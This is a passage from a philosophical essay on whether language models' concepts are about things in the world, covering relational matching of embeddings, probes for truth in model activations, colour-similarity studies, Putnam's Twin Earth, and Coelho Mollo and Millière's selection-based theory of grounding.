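But there may also be three villages 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart. At a different scale, the plan fits the villages as well as it fits the trees, and again in only one way. The trees fit the villages too, although nobody planted them as a map. If we know that the plan shows the villages, we can use the distances to work out which dot goes with which village, but we can't use them to find out whether it does show the villages.

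### Looking for truth by its relations

Researchers have used relations to search for concepts inside language models. Hänni, in a post on LessWrong, explains one such search, by Collin Burns and colleagues, as a version of a method from the philosophy of science. The method takes a theory with undefined terms, such as "electrons have charge", and gives the terms whatever meanings make the theory most nearly true. Burns and colleagues looked for a property t of a model's activity that behaves as truth should. It had to be close to 1 or −1 for every statement p, and to satisfy

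t(not p) = −t(p).

They found a property that matched the actual truth of the statements fairly well, without telling the program which statements were true.

These two conditions have the same weakness as the triangle with equal sides. If t satisfies them, so does −t, which is close to 1 for false statements. We can rule out −t by also requiring that t(p and q) be the smaller of t(p) and t(q). When p is true and q is false, "p and q" is false, so −t gives it 1. But the smaller of −t(p) and −t(q) is −1, so −t does not meet this requirement.

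The rule for "and" still doesn't single out truth. A consistent flat-earther's beliefs could satisfy all the same conditions. Hänni admits that contrived meanings can often satisfy a set of relations, and suggests considering only the features that a model has learned. That should exclude most of the contrived meanings, but a model trained on human writing could well have a feature for what some group of people believes.

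A search for a model's preferences would face a similar problem. The value of a gamble should be the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Hänni points out that the expected amount of anything follows the same rule. For example, an even chance of four yuzus or none gives an expected number of two. The relations alone therefore can't distinguish a model's preferences from its predictions.

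### Whether different networks arrive at the same relations

If networks that learned separately arrived at the same relations, they would have to share something that explains it, and one possible explanation is that they learned about the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different data and purposes are converging on the same similarities between things because the same reality lies behind all the data.

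Huh and colleagues found that among 78 image networks, those that did well on a wider range of tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another. They also compared image networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in an image network and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. Better language models agreed more closely with the image networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects weak agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise. With so few pictures, two networks could score fairly well by grouping dogs with dogs, even if they disagreed about which dogs were most alike.

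Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that networks can get higher similarity scores just by being larger. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores obtained after shuffling which items went together. Most of the apparent similarity in the overall shape of the spaces disappeared. Networks for pictures and text still had similar sets of neighbours for each item, but the distances between neighbours did not match. If this is right, a fruit's nearest neighbours could be much the same in both, but we could not assume that a distance measured in one would hold in the other.

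If items have the same neighbours in two embedding spaces, that might be enough to match the spaces. To compare embeddings from different networks, Moschella and colleagues needed anchors that they knew stood for the same words. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a program that needs no such anchors. It learns to translate one text model's embeddings into another's through a shared space, without being given paired embeddings of the same text. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the translations from genuine embeddings, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that the second network cannot distinguish. Vec2vec is also trained to recover the original embedding after translating it there and back, and to keep the distances between texts roughly the same.

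Jha and colleagues tested translations on 65,536 texts from the collection they had used for training, in batches of 8,192. The table gives their results for one translation into the model GTR. The rank is the correct text's position when the texts in its batch are sorted from most to least similar to the translation, so a perfect program would have an average rank of 1.

| Method | Average cosine with the correct embedding | Correct text ranked first | Average rank |
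|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |

The untranslated embeddings did about as well as guessing, which would give an average rank of about 4,097. Optimal transport, a standard technique for matching two sets of points so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible, got a cosine of 0.70 but almost never picked the right text. Presumably many of GTR's embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so a wrong one can still have a high cosine. A later program, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task.

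Newman's trick doesn't make such results trivial. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite him when they write that mappings between two sets of things are trivial to find, which is true if we can choose the relation after seeing the things. But Jha and colleagues used the existing distances in both spaces, so the match could have failed, as it did with optimal transport.

The result doesn't answer Harnad's objection. A program that could translate a Chinese dictionary into an English one would help someone who knew English, but someone who knew neither language would only have two dictionaries that define unfamiliar words with other unfamiliar words. Both models in the table also learned from text that people wrote, so they may agree because people describe things in similar ways rather than because of what the world is like.

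### Matching people's colours

Genji Kawakita and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on people, in *Is my "red" your "red"?* They collected judgements of how similar 93 colours looked, from people with typical colour vision and from people with atypical colour vision. There are 93 × 92 / 2 = 4,278 pairs of different colours, so they combined the answers of many people and compared groups instead of individuals. They then searched for the matching m between two groups' colours that made

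Σ (D(i, j) − D′(m(i), m(j)))²

as small as possible, where D and D′ are the dissimilarities for the two groups. The program did not know that one group's red was supposed to go with the other's.

We can see how this works with three colours. Suppose that the dissimilarities for one group are 2 between red and orange, 5 between red and blue, and 6 between orange and blue. Another group's colours have lost their labels, and the dissimilarities are 2.2 between X and Y, 5.3 between X and Z, and 5.8 between Y and Z. If red is X, orange is Y and blue is Z, the total error is

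0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.17.

Exchanging red and orange raises the error to 1.17, and the other four matchings have errors of at least 18. The correct matching has the lowest error, but slightly noisier data could have led us to confuse red with orange. With 93 colours, the number of possible matchings has 145 digits, so a program is extremely unlikely to find the correct one by luck.

When Kawakita and colleagues compared groups of people with typical colour vision, the best matching generally paired each colour with itself or a close neighbour. They could not correctly match colours between these groups and people with atypical colour vision. This makes sense because someone who finds certain reds and greens hard to tell apart will judge them similar, and that changes the relations among many of the other colours.

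The study's title refers to John Locke's question of whether the same flower could produce in one person the experience that another has on seeing a different colour. Neither would notice, because both would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow. A swap might leave every judgement of similarity unchanged if colours were arranged as evenly as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but they are not. A strong yellow, for example, is much lighter than a strong blue, so someone who saw yellow as the rest of us see blue would presumably judge strong yellow to be closer to black than to white. The successful matching therefore counts against such swaps being common among people with typical colour vision, though group results could hide a few unusual individuals.

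The matching doesn't rule out a more thorough difference. Another person's colour experiences could all be unlike ours but related to one another in the same way, just as the villages are related like the trees. The judgements wouldn't reveal this. Some researchers think an experience of colour consists entirely of its relations to other experiences, which would make any further difference impossible. The matching can't confirm that view, because both sides predict the same judgements.

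In 2024, Kawakita and colleagues also published similarity judgements for the 93 colours collected from language models. GPT-4's judgements matched those of people with typical colour vision remarkably well, and GPT-3.5's less well. Few people would conclude that GPT-4 sees red as we do. Anyone who thinks matching judgements are strong evidence of matching experiences in people, but not in GPT-4, needs another reason to treat the two cases differently, such as that people have similar eyes and brains.

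The failed match with atypical vision shows only that the relations differ between the two groups and, if the judgements reflect experience, that at least some of the experiences differ too. It does not show what any particular green looks like to someone in either group.

### Relations, contact and community

Relations among concepts are probably enough to settle the meaning of some words, such as "and". Anyone who reliably infers both "A" and "B" from "A and B", and infers "A and B" from "A" and "B" together, seems to understand its meaning completely. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued more broadly that meaning comes largely from a concept's role among other concepts, and that language models therefore probably capture important parts of meaning.

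A thought experiment by Hilary Putnam shows why many philosophers don't accept that relations among concepts settle what words such as "water" are about. He imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water and fills the lakes, but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet had studied chemistry, people on both would have related their word for the local liquid to other words in the same way, yet Putnam argued that the two words were about different liquids. The difference seems to come from the liquid around the speakers, since the relations among their concepts were the same.

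Linking a few concepts to things in the world may be enough to link the rest, as two labels were for the trees. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested something like this in 2022. They showed language models some colour words with the numbers that make up each colour on a screen, such as (255, 0, 0) for red, and asked for the numbers for other colour words. GPT-3 did well, though it had learned only from text. In another test, the models had to describe the position of one character that differed from the rest in a small grid of typed characters. After a few examples, GPT-3 could use direction words that the examples had not included. It could also do the task when the whole grid was rotated, so it was not just repeating familiar uses of "left" and "north". The smaller models could not do this.

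In these tests the examples serve as the two labels, and GPT-3 gets the rest from the relations it learned from text. This modestly supports the measuring view, though the labels are themselves only numbers and characters. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), if language models can refer to things at all, relational structure will have to be part of the explanation. That seems right, though it leaves open what else the explanation must include.

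Alternatively, a community might supply the connection. Putnam could talk about elms by relying on people who could recognise them, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested in 2024 that language models might refer to things in a similar way. The word "elm" in their training text already has a history that leads back to elms, and a model's use of the word might continue it. But a parrot could repeat "elm" without referring to anything, so a speaker may have to do more than pass the word on. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that the missing requirement is intention. The same sentence can express different thoughts on different occasions, and the speaker's intention determines which interpretation is correct. If language models have no such intentions, their sentences have no meaning of their own.

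### A history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet the requirements without seeing or touching anything. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. A representation of dogs might be connected to dogs themselves, to images and movements, to other words, to facts in a database, or to what two speakers have agreed to mean. They argue that only the connection to dogs themselves, which they call referential grounding, can solve the problem. They think Harnad's own solution doesn't go far enough, because it links words to sensory representations without explaining what makes those representations about anything. Harnad replies in his post that he meant a capacity to deal with the things themselves.

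The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in 2026, sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire, but that isn't its function, so it can't misrepresent anything. Some cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions, because they respond to edges and evolution favoured them for doing so. When an optical illusion makes such a cell respond to an edge that isn't there, the cell fails to perform its function, so we can say that it misrepresents the scene.

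Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because people wrote the training text and most of it reflects their dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard about it from others.

The second condition is harder to meet, because models first learn to predict the next piece of text, and their success depends only on the text. The main argument that they can meet it is about a later stage of training. If people choose the more accurate answer from each pair, and the model is then trained to give more answers like those, the training strengthens internal states that help the model get the facts right. Those states then have the function of tracking facts about the world, even if they sometimes fail, as the cell does.

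The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that this later training is a fairly marginal part of building a language model, and that it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is has little to do with whether its states have meaning. Simple animals have states that represent things, and a complicated machine might have none. This is a fair answer on their theory, but someone convinced by Grindrod's point may take it as a reason to doubt the theory.

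A more serious difficulty is that the people who compare the answers can reward only what they believe is accurate. If most of them share a mistake about yuzus, training will favour states that lead the model to repeat it. We could then say that the states' function is to track yuzus, which they get wrong, or to track what people believe about yuzus, which they get right. The history of selection fits both descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. Explaining how a system works may not require settling this, but the question here is what its concepts are about.

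They argue more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in limited domains. Their example is the Othello transformer, which came to represent the board because that helped it predict moves. When experimenters altered this representation, its predictions changed to match the altered board. Othello is an unusually tidy case because its rules determine which moves are legal, while most text has no such underlying rules.

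Their theory also oddly implies that two identical models can differ in meaning. Suppose someone fills an untrained network with random numbers and by chance gets exactly the numbers of a trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the random network's states would be about nothing, because it has no history of training. A philosopher who thinks that relations among concepts are enough would say that either both networks have meaning or neither does. No experiment on the two networks could settle this disagreement, because they would behave identically.

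Cameras and robot bodies don't automatically help settle what a model's concepts are about. CLIP succeeds whenever it matches a picture with the right caption, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this selects for anything beyond matching. They also deny that a language model gains anything just because its output goes to a robot. In a 2026 summary of the paper, they are more hopeful about recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn to see, act and succeed in the same training.

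Wojciech Kryszak commented under the summary that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers, such as those that hold a temperature steady, until the controllers' internal states guide them successfully. If that is enough for meaning, the states of a good thermostat have meaning too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they claim only that a state can be about something, not that the system understands it. But then they would be crediting a language model with much less than the yuzu grower has. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but says the problem is still unsolved.

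Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that don't match human concepts. If selection determines what a state is about, and training selects for different things than evolution and childhood do, a model's nearest equivalent of YUZU might cover a slightly different range of things. Its relations to LEMON and MANDARIN could still be very similar to those of our concept. Comparing these relations alone would not reveal the difference, so someone would also have to check which fruit the model applies its concept to.
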